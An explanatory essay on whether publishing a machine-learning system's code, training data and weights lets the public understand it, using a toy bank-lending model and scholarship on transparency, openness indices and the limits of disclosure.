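# Whether publishing source code, training data and model weights makes machine-learning systems understandable to the public

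## What a machine-learning system is made of and what can be published

A machine-learning system is a computer program that gets part of its behaviour from examples rather than getting all of it from rules a programmer wrote. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, social networks use them to rank posts, and chatbots run on very large ones. The people affected rarely know how the systems work, and for nearly two decades scholars and campaigners have urged the makers to publish what is inside them. The effect of doing so depends on what the systems contain that can be published.

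The demand began with systems much simpler than a chatbot. Danielle Keats Citron, an American law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that government agencies had begun to let software decide who got welfare benefits, and that programmers sometimes changed the law by accident when they turned it into code. People who lost benefits that way could hardly find the mistake, so Citron wanted agencies to publish their source code. Frank Pasquale, another law professor, made a similar complaint about private firms, first with Citron in *The Scored Society* (2014), on credit scores, and then in *The Black Box Society* (2015), which also covered search engines and finance. Pasquale argued that companies were learning more and more about people who could find out almost nothing about the companies. But he was willing to have some secrets disclosed only to qualified examiners, not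 to the public.

In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) renewed the case for transparency about the large models behind chatbots. They argued that social media companies' secrecy about moderation and data sharing had led to serious harm, and noted that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out even the model's size.

The benefits software in Citron's case ran mostly on rules that people had written into the code, so anyone with the code also had the rules. In a machine-learning system, the code alone does not contain the rules the system follows.

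### The parts, in a model small enough to see whole

According to *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness*, by the European think tank Open Future, people in the field now agree on the key elements of an AI system. *Source code* is the human-written instructions that train or run a model. *Training data* are the examples from which the model learns. *Model weights* (many writers say "parameters") are numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A running product usually also has *configuration values*, which are settings, such as thresholds and switches, that are kept outside the code and change what the system does.

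Suppose a bank lends by income alone. Its training code looks at past borrowers, finds the highest income among those who defaulted and the lowest among those who repaid, and sets a cutoff halfway between:

cutoff = (highest defaulter's income + lowest repayer's income) ÷ 2

A second scrap of code runs the model. It accepts applicants at or above the cutoff and refuses the rest.

The bank's village branch has records of two defaulters, who earned 10 and 14 (in thousands), and two repayers, who earned 22 and 30, so its cutoff is (14 + 22) ÷ 2 = 18. At the city branch, the defaulters earned 20 and 26 and the repayers earned 34 and 40, so the cutoff is (26 + 34) ÷ 2 = 30. Both branches run the same code, but an applicant with an income of 25 would get a loan in the village and be refused one in the city.

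If the bank published only the code, a reader would learn how the system calculates any cutoff. The reader could see that only two of the four borrowers affect it. If the villager who defaulted on an income of 10 had earned 3 instead, the cutoff would still be 18. The reader could also see that the cutoff puts some past borrowers on the wrong side unless every defaulter earned less than every repayer. But the applicant with 25 would still learn nothing about the loan.

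That applicant can get an answer from the weights. This model has a single weight, the cutoff, and anyone who knows that it is 18 and that the program compares incomes with it can predict every decision the village branch will make, including what would happen if the applicant earned less. (Real models can have billions of weights, and predicting behaviour from them is far harder.) But nobody could work out from the cutoff who the borrowers were, because many pairs of incomes have their midpoint at 18, such as 14 and 22, 10 and 26, or 17 and 19.

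Publishing only the data, by contrast, leaves out how the program chooses a cutoff. The four village records fit any cutoff above 14 and up to 22. Another programmer might have set the cutoff at 19, the midpoint between the defaulters' mean (12) and the repayers' mean (26). An applicant with 18.5 would be rejected under that cutoff but accepted under a cutoff of 18. With both data and code, a reader can rerun the training and check that it produces 18.

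Recreating the weights takes a second for the toy bank, but it can take a great deal of computing for a large model. This is a problem when a developer publishes everything except the weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), for example, released weights for 16 models of one design, the only ones cleared for release. For 48 training runs of another design, it published the recipes and test results but not the weights, so anyone who wants those models has to train them again.

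A prediction of the system's output can be wrong if the configuration isn't public, even when every other part is. Suppose the village branch keeps a safety margin in a settings file, and the program adds it to the cutoff before comparing incomes. With a margin of 0, the applicant with an income of 25 gets the loan. If someone changes the margin to 8, the effective cutoff rises from 18 to 26 and the same applicant is refused, although the code, data and weight haven't changed.

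In a language model, much of this configuration is prose. The operator of a chatbot commonly places a *system prompt*, a block of instructions in ordinary language, before the user's text, and the same weights can answer differently under a different prompt. Settings sent with a request can also change the answers. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Swiss language models with an optional "thinking" mode for harder problems, which a flag sent with the request turns on. On the smaller model, which has 8 billion weights, the flag raises scores in mathematical reasoning by up to 20 points without changing any weights. A tester who left it off would describe a noticeably weaker system than the one used by someone who had turned it on.

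Even if the bank published its code, records, cutoff and margin, a reader could not learn why it judged people by income and not by, say, their history of paying bills, or why it trained on these four borrowers. They may have been the only ones on file, or an employee may have dropped a few cases that narrowed or closed the gap between the groups. The four published numbers would be the same either way. The reasons, if they can be found at all, are in a memo or in somebody's memory.

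### Degrees of openness

A developer can publish some parts of a machine-learning system and withhold others, and companies have called very different combinations "open".

The most familiar label is "open-weight model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to any model whose weights are publicly available, and adds that such a release is irreversible. A model can have this label even if its training code and data are unpublished. In the toy case, the bank would publish only the number 18.

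The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, set stricter requirements in 2024 with its Open Source AI Definition. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must release the weights, the complete code that trains and runs the system, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the data, including how they were obtained, selected and filtered, and list the data that others can download or buy.

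Some of the data may stay private, which is contested. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends this exception with an example from medical AI. A hospital cannot release patient records, but a second hospital could follow a detailed description of the data to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The Initiative also rejects the comparison of training data to source code. It argues that developers can reliably rebuild ordinary software from its source, while even the creators of an AI system struggle to repeat a training run. Opponents of the exception hold that nobody can fully reproduce the system or examine it properly without all the data. The Initiative answers that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

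The two bank branches show the effect of the exception. Suppose the village branch publishes its code, its cutoff of 18 and a description of its data (four past borrowers, their incomes and whether they repaid). The city branch follows the same recipe with its own borrowers and gets a cutoff of 30, so the branches disagree about everyone who earns at least 18 but less than 30. A fuller description would narrow the gap. But an outsider who has only a description can reuse the recipe without being able to confirm that it produced the cutoff of 18.

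*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) offers a finer scale. It distinguishes completeness, meaning how many components a developer releases, from openness, meaning whether the licences let people reuse them freely. It lists 17 components and sorts releases into three cumulative classes. Class III, "Open Model", requires the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), the final weights and some documentation, including a short "data card" that describes the training data. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and testing the model. Class I, "Open Science", adds the datasets, the code that cleaned them, and weights saved at intermediate stages of training. A restrictive licence on one component can disqualify a release from its class, although the datasets may carry any licence or none. Developers classify their own models, and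 the framework relies on other people to dispute false claims.

| Kind of release | Weights | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Yes | Optional | Optional |
| Class III, Open Model | Yes | Optional | Short description |
| Class II, Open Tooling | Yes | Yes | Short description |
| Open Source AI Definition | Yes | Yes | Detailed description, plus the data the developer may lawfully share |
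| Class I, Open Science | Yes, with intermediate stages | Yes | Yes |

The documents in this scheme matter because they can explain choices about the data. White and colleagues recommend that a data card describe the motivation for a dataset and how its makers collected it. The toy bank could have used one to explain why it chose income and these four borrowers, but this would be the bank's own account, and a reader could not test it against the numbers. The framework's 17 components do not include a running product's system prompt or the thresholds its operator has set, so a service can use a Class I model and still behave in ways outsiders cannot predict.

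People usually call a model fully open when its weights, training data and training code are all public. One such model is Apertus 1.5, for which Xu and colleagues released the weights, intermediate versions, training code and a list through which anyone can download every dataset they used. They also count "open values" as part of openness, and published a charter of the principles meant to guide the models' behaviour, which partly serves as a statement of purpose. The release of Instella-MoE, a model with 16 billion weights, is similar in scope. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists weights from every major stage of training, the code, the data mixtures and the training configurations. Training configurations are the settings of the training run and part of the recipe, and they differ from the configuration values that steer a product in use.

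The first Apertus models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and although this data is public, no person will ever read all of it.

### How much developers publish

Few models are fully open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. Companies earned one point for each of 100 items of information they disclosed adequately, such as the size of their training data. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

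Five of the thirteen companies (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta) released the weights of their flagship model. Only IBM released code that others could use to train and run its model. Companies disclosed the least about training data. On five items covering the data's size, languages, subject areas, accessibility and replicability, they averaged 15%, and eight of them scored zero. Wan and colleagues expect some improvement from the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The standard for prompts is lenient, since a company earns that point by disclosing the default system prompt of a single distribution channel.

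The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, when Bommasani and colleagues ran the first edition. Part of the latest fall reflects a harder test, because the team rewrote it for 2025, made several items stricter, and kept only nine of the hundred unchanged. But some companies also disclosed less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, and a year later it no longer did.

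The Index measures information, which a company can disclose without releasing any material. The software firm Writer scored 72 without releasing its weights. DeepSeek and Alibaba released theirs and scored 32 and 26, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A person who downloads a model from either company gets the weights, the equivalent of the bank's "18", but little information about how they were produced.

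People now also mostly download such models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied the records of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and had annotators look up details of 2,875 popular models. Models with available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022. By 2025 their share had fallen to about 39%, and open-weight models without disclosed data had overtaken those that met the open-source standard for the first time. Downloads are a rough measure of use because automatic software fetches many files that nobody needs, though Longpre and colleagues tried to filter out such traffic.

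The most recent count, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), runs to August 2026. It scores 41 releases on the 24 Index items that concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from bulk text. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19 points out of 24, and the 14 that Islam and Zaman class as open source or reproducible averaged 16.07. They point out that part of this gap is built in, because access to code and data helped decide both the grouping and the score. None of the open-weight releases included training code or a description good enough for an outsider to replicate the data.

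Developers do not always disclose as much about a new release as they did about the previous one. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases, and the later one scored lower in 11 pairs and higher in only six. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and gave the proportion drawn from each, but its later reports have no equivalent. All 14 releases in the most open group earned the points for training code and replicable data, but none earned the point for stating how the text divides among languages. Anyone without the skill and computers to rebuild one of those datasets and measure the division must rely on someone else to do it.

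## What it means for the public to understand a system

A person can have every part of a system and still not understand it. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this distinction in February 2025, in a dispute over a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator had turned a customer down because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which assesses credit by computer, rated her a bad risk. When she asked why, the information she got included a score that made her look very creditworthy. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation she could follow, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough.

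Writers on the subject often use "transparency" to mean both access to a system and an understanding of it. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) list seven definitions of the word, including the disclosure of whatever others need to reproduce a system's results and an explanation that helps people see how the system works. They complain that policymakers and engineers misunderstand each other as a result. Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise equating seeing a system with knowing it. It helps to distinguish disclosure, which makes material available, from understanding, which a reader may or may not gain from that material.

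### Behaviour, mechanism and origins

Understanding a system's *behaviour* means being able to say what it will do, and what it would do if the input were different. Understanding its *mechanism* means knowing which internal steps produce an output. Understanding its *origins* means knowing which data, choices and purposes shaped it. In the toy example of the village bank, which lends to anyone earning at least 18, applicants could learn a lot about the behaviour from one another, since the bank refuses people earning 17 and accepts people earning 19. The mechanism is a comparison of the applicant's income with 18. The origins are the data on four past borrowers, the midpoint rule and the reasons for considering income.

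A person can predict a system's behaviour almost correctly and still be wrong about how it works. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. If the software uses age and criminal record but not race, an outsider could still match its predictions fairly well with a rule that mentions race, because age and criminal record both correlate with race in the American data Rudin has worked with. A defendant who took that rule as an explanation might then challenge a step that the program doesn't contain, when the complaint should be about how it uses arrest records.

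Understanding one decision is also different from understanding the whole system. The Austrian customer wanted to understand the decision about her. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling from the Court of Justice of the European Union, one suitable answer could be to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. She might learn, for example, that she would have got the phone with one fewer credit card. That answer covers her own case and small variations on it, but tells her almost nothing about how the firm scores other people.

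In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel warns against mistaking an understanding of one part of a program for an understanding of the whole. Anyone may be able to follow a single path through a program, such as one that immediately ends in an error message, while no one can follow the rest. Creel also discusses LIME, a tool that fits a simple model to a complicated model's answers for inputs similar to a single case. Applied to a program that diagnoses illness, LIME might give a doctor a short list of reasons for "flu", such as sneezing, a headache and no fatigue. The program's diagnosis depended on hundreds or thousands of small factors, and the program never made such a list. The doctor learns something useful about this patient but can't assume that it holds for the next one.

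Someone who knows a system's whole rule may still be unable to explain a single decision, because they may not know that an input was mistyped. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 inputs, and Rudin reports that typing errors seem to be common. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

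### What stands in the way

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or government hides how its system works. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between learned models and human reasoning. Training adjusts many numbers at once to get good results, and nothing in that process makes the numbers correspond to concepts people use. An expert with full access may therefore be unable to make sense of them.

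Disclosure removes secrecy about whatever the developer publishes. It doesn't teach anyone to read code, but it lets people who already can examine the system, and it gives others something to learn from or take to an expert. Publication doesn't change the mismatch, which is also a difficulty for the people who built the model, even though they always had the weights. Publication may bring in more researchers to work on it, but that is a hope about future research.

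Rudin calls a model a "black box" if it is proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. This definition covers two of Burrell's sources of opacity but leaves out lack of skill, which matters when the reader is a member of the public. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that some people treat opacity as a property of a system and others treat it as a fact about what a person is in a position to know. Lack of skill has to be a fact about the person, because one reader can understand a page of code that another cannot.

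Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill, and asks what skilled people with full access can still fail to know. The answer divides transparency into three kinds:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. A machine-learning system has two algorithms, the one that learns and the one that training produces. At the village bank, the first finds a midpoint and the second compares incomes with 18.
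- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with the hardware and data in use at the time.

Creel argues that people can have any one kind of transparency without the others. Cosmologists, for example, knew what two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, were supposed to calculate. But when scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in both and compared the results, they found coding errors that nobody in the field had known about. Even experts using popular scientific software had functional transparency without full structural transparency.

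Run transparency can fail even when the code is correct. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the program won't reveal that. In a more ordinary case, a reader who doesn't know that someone changed the village bank's safety margin will be wrong about some applicants.

Knowing about a run also includes knowing about the data, which can reveal something about a system's origins. Google researchers once generated pictures that an image-recognition network would classify as dumbbells, and the dumbbells had arms attached. They guessed that the network had learned only from photographs of people holding dumbbells. But Creel's scheme has no separate category for a system's purpose, so a person with all three kinds of transparency would know how a system works and what went into it, but might not know why anyone wanted it.

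### Four published systems

A citizen who received every weight, file and line of code of a large model could not work through them by hand in a lifetime. If a model has 8 billion weights, like the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, and uses them all for each fragment of text it produces, each fragment takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. A citizen who did one sum a second, day and night, would need about 500 years to check a single fragment. If the files included the 15 trillion fragments of text that the first Apertus models learned from, reading them at five a second would take about 95,000 years.

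Creel gives two answers to the objection that this is only a problem of time because a person could in principle inspect every step. The philosopher Paul Humphreys made a similar point about computer simulations. Creel's first answer is that if the inspection takes longer than a human life, the program is opaque in practice. The second is that a person who did finish would have followed every sum without knowing how the sums together produced the result, or how much each one contributed.

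A citizen with a powerful enough computer can run a published model, ask it whatever she likes, then change a word and ask again. She learns how it behaves one input at a time. She could learn much of this from a public chatbot without having any of the files, but with her own copy, nobody else can change the model while she is studying it.

A published rule is much easier for the public to understand when it is only five lines long. Doctors use one such rule, the CHADS₂ score, to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) gives the rule as one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or a brief stroke-like attack. A total of 0 means a risk of 1.9%, and the maximum of 6 means 18.2%. A 76-year-old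 with high blood pressure scores 2, for a risk of 4.0%. If she had also had a stroke, she would score 4 and her risk would be 8.5%. Anyone who can add can understand the rule's behaviour and mechanism, both as a whole and for their own case. A reader could even write out all 32 possible combinations of answers.

A panel of experts chose the points in the five-line score, and a patient can't tell from the score why they gave an earlier stroke two points and not three. Ustun and Rudin describe how other medical scores were developed, and some of the reasons behind them are hard to guess. The developers of one score for chest pain multiplied their statistical weights by eight because that was the smallest factor that gave them sensible whole numbers. In another project, physicians insisted that the model include a particular sign on the electrocardiogram.

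CHADS₂ is an easy case because people wrote it by hand, but a learned model can be just as short. Rudin describes one with three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes and predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin concludes that developers should build models people can read for high-stakes decisions, which would prevent Burrell's mismatch. The argument is strongest for data in meaningful columns, such as age or income. Rudin concedes that even defining a readable model is much harder for images, and nobody has built a chatbot as simple as the three-rule model.

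The output of even a short program can be impossible to predict. A cryptographic hash function turns any piece of data into a string of fixed length, and programmers use it to check that nobody has altered a file. SHA-256, a common one, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 letters and digits that begin with d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence produces a string that begins with ef537f25. The program is public, and a patient student could carry out every step on paper, but nobody knows how to predict the output without doing the whole calculation. Creel allows for this possibility in a note on computations that have no shortcut.

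A reader can understand every step of a cryptographic hash function and still be unable to predict how a small change in the input will affect the output, even when the function is short, public and involves no machine learning. Cryptographers design hashes to be unpredictable, and nobody designs language models that way, so the example doesn't show that large models are equally unpredictable. They may have many regularities for people to find, but a complete and readable program doesn't guarantee that any exist.

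The public can know every step of a procedure without knowing why it was designed that way. IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher, in the early 1970s, and the American government made it an official standard in 1977. Anyone could look up the full procedure and encrypt a message with it. But the procedure relied on eight tables of numbers, and IBM did not publish its reasons for choosing those numbers. The National Security Agency had been involved, and some outsiders suspected a deliberate weakness. The published steps didn't settle whether there was one.

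Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new way of attacking ciphers such as the Data Encryption Standard. They found that the standard resisted the attack surprisingly well, while slightly altered versions were much weaker, which suggested that the resistance was deliberate. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed that the design team had known about the attack and had chosen the cipher's tables to withstand it. Publishing the tables helped, because Biham and Shamir would otherwise have had nothing to test. But it still took some of the world's best cryptographers to work out one reason for the design, well over a decade after it was published, and the confirmation came from a member of the design team.

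### Which public

The readers in these cases were unusually patient, and real readers may not look at all. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a *critical audience*, meaning informed people who are willing to examine it and question what they find. They adapt the idea from writing about glitches in digital art. A glitch makes people think about the technology only if they take it to mean something, and most people just blame the device.

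Their main example is the 2050 Calculator, a model of energy use and emissions that the British government opened to everyone. Its developers noticed that very few people read the documentation. They also felt that people became less inclined to dispute the model's results once it was open. If they were right, publication made the model more credible although hardly anyone had checked it. Kolkman gathered these impressions from the developers during fieldwork on eight government and industry models, and there was no closed version of the Calculator for comparison. They are a reason to ask who has read a published system, but they don't show how often openness creates false confidence.

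Even insiders may understand only part of a system. A developer of Pensim2, another British government model, told Kolkman how the program used its parameters but had "no idea how those parameters were developed in the first place". A critical audience needs some distance as well as skill. The United States Congressional Budget Office, which reviewed Pensim2, was well qualified because it used the same type of model. Kemper and Kolkman think it unlikely, for the same reason, that the Office would have questioned whether that type of model was the right one.

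"The public understands this system" could mean that each citizen does, or that a few people do and the rest can rely on them. The first standard is very demanding, and people don't insist on it in most of life. Many patients with atrial fibrillation have never seen the five lines of CHADS₂, a score that estimates stroke risk. Their doctor adds up the points and tells them the risk. With a machine-learning system, the few must obtain the material, make sense of it, and explain what they find in words others can use, and everyone else needs some reason to believe them. Disclosure meets the first of these conditions. The others depend on what ordinary readers can take in and on how reliable the intermediaries have been.

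In *Explaining Credit Scores*, Langenbucher and Bauer criticise the Court in the European ruling for asking whether a consumer could follow the formula and neglecting the professionals who could have audited it on her behalf. They also see a danger in explanations that tell a customer what would have changed her score, such as having one credit card fewer. Many such explanations are possible, and if only the scoring firm has the model, it can choose the ones that make its decisions look best. Neither the customer nor an independent observer could easily detect this. Langenbucher and Bauer propose that a neutral body see the model and write the explanations itself. This is a good argument for giving experts restricted access, but it doesn't require the firm to publish anything.

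Different intermediaries also need different information. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, point out that test scores may help a researcher or a customer but mean little to an investor or a policymaker. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on company disclosure and is a client of Allison-Hope.) Mei and colleagues add that too much information can overwhelm people and lower their trust. A release that gives a cryptographer everything she needs may be useless to a tenant rejected by a screening program.

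### Prediction, explanation and contest

Three tests can be used to compare what different readers learn from different materials. The first is whether the reader can *predict* what the system does. A tester gives her an input she hasn't seen, asks what the system will output, then changes the input and asks again. She should do better than someone who hasn't read the published material, since people can guess a good deal about a chatbot just from having used one. Running her own copy gives her the outputs only for the inputs she tries. To predict more widely, she needs a pattern that also holds for other inputs, and she will never find one if the system is a cryptographic hash function.

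To *explain* what the system does, the reader must say which steps led to the output, and which data and choices led to those steps. The explanation must describe how the system actually works. If a program ignores race, a rule based on race does not explain its predictions, even if the rule matches them. A reader can sometimes explain the steps without knowing what led to them. In 1977, for example, a competent outsider could have explained exactly how the Data Encryption Standard scrambled a message, but not why its tables contained those numbers.

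The reader can *contest* what the system does if she can give good grounds for saying that a decision, or the system as a whole, is wrong. Sometimes seeing what a model leaves out is enough. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Judges and defence lawyers would see the omission in a model they could read. Grounds can also come from how a system was made. An applicant who knows only that the village bank's cutoff is 18 can predict a refusal. If she also has the records, she can object that the cutoff rests on the incomes of two people.

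A reader may be able to contest a decision that she couldn't have predicted. Suppose a tax office runs every return's reference number through SHA-256 and audits the returns whose hexadecimal hash begins with 0, about one in sixteen. No taxpayer can foresee the result by looking at her number. But if the office audits her, she can run the public program, and if her hash doesn't begin with 0, she can prove the audit was a mistake. She still needs somebody with the power to call it off, which publishing the program doesn't provide. The Austrian customer, by contrast, already had a final ruling from a court in her own country that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not giving her meaningful information, but she still didn't have the explanation.

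## The argument that seeing inside is not understanding

People who call for transparency seldom explain how publishing a system would lead to anyone controlling it. In *Seeing without knowing*, the media and technology scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford set out the missing reasoning in order to criticise it. According to this reasoning, observing a system gives insight into it, and that insight produces the knowledge people need to govern the system and hold its makers to account. On this view, every additional fact helps observers judge whether the system works as intended and what should change.

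They object to each step from observation to insight, knowledge and control. Observation doesn't reliably produce insight, because what people notice depends on their tools and their own stake in the matter, and because the reasoning assumes a competent and interested audience. Insight isn't enough for knowledge, because a person can inspect a system's parts without learning how it behaves or how it came about. Knowledge doesn't lead to control unless somebody is able to act on it. Their example is the trade in personal data, which had so far withstood calls to open it up.

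A dispute about truth underlies these objections. Ananny and Crawford think the chain depends on the idea that a statement is true if it corresponds to a fact, so people get closer to the truth by collecting more facts. They prefer pragmatism, the school of William James, who held that ideas become true by helping people deal with the rest of their experience. This is the weakest part of their case, and the rest doesn't depend on it. Someone who thinks truth is correspondence to the facts can still say that the facts in a file of weights aren't the ones a loan applicant needs.

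### Six limits on understanding

The article lists ten limits of transparency. Four mainly concern its effects. Transparency can fail to change how the powerful behave, harm vulnerable people, suggest a false choice between total secrecy and total openness, and fail to build trust. The other six concern whether anyone would understand a published system.

One of Ananny and Crawford's objections to transparency is that it can put seeing before understanding. They draw on the history of education. Friedrich Froebel, who founded the kindergarten, gave children objects to combine so that they would discover how patterns arise from parts. Seymour Papert's programming language LOGO let children build working models of complex systems, and later designers of construction kits deliberately hid some processes to make others easier to play with. The lesson is that people learn about a complex system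 by interacting with it, and that looking inside is not enough. This is a good objection to publishing code for people to read, but a much weaker one to publishing weights, because people can experiment with a model they have downloaded.

Transparency also has technical limits. In 2015, Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas. The engineers had complete access to the system and, according to Ananny and Crawford, could not say precisely where the problem arose. Many people presumed that the system had trained on too few Black faces, but it had earlier mistaken people of all races for dogs. If insiders with complete access can't find a fault, publication can't guarantee that outsiders will. It might still help them, since anyone with the training pictures could have checked how many Black faces they included.

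Ananny and Crawford point out that even the complete code, training data and test data would show a system at only one moment, because some systems keep learning and platforms keep changing their settings. Suppose the village bank, whose cutoff is 18, retrains its model after every loan, and a borrower who earns 20 defaults. The highest income among defaulters rises from 14 to 20 and the lowest among repayers is still 22, so the cutoff becomes (20 + 22) ÷ 2 = 21. An applicant earning 19 who had read the old cutoff would wrongly expect a loan. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model doesn't change in this way, but what people learn from it may no longer apply to the company's service.

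Disclosure can bury important facts under unimportant ones, by accident or on purpose. A company that has to hand over its records might print all of them, so that an investigator has to search hundreds of reams of paper by hand. Volume is less of an obstacle in a computer file, because a program can search the file for a name or phrase.

Disclosure also puts a burden on individuals, who have to find the information, interpret it, decide whether it matters and compare it with what other firms have released. Ananny and Crawford liken such a person to the perfectly informed customer of economic theory, whom they call "a persistent fiction".

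Experts could interpret the released material for the public, but professions try to control who may do their work and who may judge it, and much of what they know is tacit and unwritten. Experts can also use public information to confuse people. Tobacco companies drew on published science to keep producing alternative explanations of their products' effects. This gives the public reason to ask who is interpreting a release and who pays them, though it doesn't show that experts are usually untrustworthy.

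### Looking across a system

Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system instead of inside it. By a system they mean people, institutions, habits and rules as well as code and data, and they think its power comes from how these connect. The Austrian customer who couldn't get a phone contract would not have learned from reading the scoring program why the phone company relied on the score, or why she still had no explanation after winning in court. Finding out would mean examining the phone company, the scoring firm and the authorities that should have enforced the ruling.

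They also turn each limit into a question. If exposure doesn't shame a company, what protects it? If the builders can't explain a system's failures, should they put it into use, or build it at all? These are useful questions, but the article offers no procedure for answering them, and many of the answers are in documents that somebody would have to release. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), which takes up the critique, notes that outsiders often can't find out what purpose a public algorithm serves, what the contract says about the data, or how anyone plans to check the results. Looking across a system therefore also requires disclosure, though more of contracts and plans than of code.

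### Source code and proof of fairness

Kroll, Huey and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, reached a similar conclusion on more technical grounds. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), they argued that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

Publishing source code is often insufficient, partly because reading code is a poor way to predict what a program will do. Heartbleed, a security flaw that threatened most internet users, came from a common programming mistake, yet it went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. The other way to study a program is to run it, but a tester can try only some of the possible inputs. Even if each of the 130 or so inputs to the COMPAS court score had only two possible values, there would be about 10³⁹ combinations.

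There is also a mathematical limit. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever finish. Kroll and colleagues cite a related theorem by Henry Rice, which extends this result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a regulator had a checker that could always determine whether a lending program would ever refuse somebody called Smith. Someone could take any computation that might run forever and write a lending program that runs it first and then refuses every Smith. This program would refuse a Smith only if the computation finished. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any computation finishes, so it cannot exist, because Turing showed that no program can do this in every case.

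The theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but people can still check particular ones. Anyone can see that the village bank's program compares an income with a cutoff and ignores names. Kroll and colleagues also explain that code makes testing more powerful, because if the code shows that a program treats a whole class of inputs alike, a tester can try one of them and infer the rest. Without the code, someone who has seen the village bank refuse an income of 17 and accept 19 can't rule out a special rule for 25.

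Lotteries are a harder case, because the complete code and the list of entrants may not show that the draw was honest. The United States, for example, gives out some visas by lottery. If a program assigns each applicant a random number and picks the lowest, an official who wants a friend to win can rerun it until the friend is picked, then announce that result. If the friend has a one-in-a-thousand chance each time, this takes a thousand runs on average, which a computer can do quickly. Every run follows the published code exactly. More generally, people can't tell from a rule alone whether the agency used it in their case.

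On whether disclosure is necessary, Kroll and colleagues describe cryptographic methods an agency could use to prove that it had applied the same rule to everyone without revealing the rule. They say such a proof would not show that the rule was a good one.

Kroll and colleagues' claim is about proving fairness, and it applies less clearly to understanding. A cryptographic proof might convince an applicant that the bank treated her like everyone else without showing her how it decides. Someone might also learn a great deal about a lottery from its published code and still be unable to prove that it was honest. So disclosure could be unnecessary for showing that a process is fair but necessary for understanding it. Kroll and colleagues also call transparency "a helpful tool for governance in many cases".

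### The argument in five premises

The objections come from different fields, but a critic can combine those that concern understanding into one argument:

1. The source code doesn't contain the rule that the system learned.
2. The weights contain the rule, but not in a form that people can read.
3. The training data don't show why anyone chose them.
4. Any release is a snapshot of a system that may change.
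5. Most people can't read any of this material.

A critic might conclude that disclosure gives the public no understanding of a system, or only that disclosure alone is not enough for understanding. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* comes close to the first, stronger conclusion when it states that transparency "falsely equates seeing with knowing". It cites Ananny and Crawford, but they wrote only that people *sometimes* equate the two, and they allowed that holding a system to account may require access to its code.

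The premise about code is correct for behaviour that a system learns in training. As Kroll and colleagues put it, the code exposes the learning method but not the rule learned from the data. The premise doesn't apply to the parts that programmers wrote by hand, so Citron's demand for the source code of benefits software was sensible.

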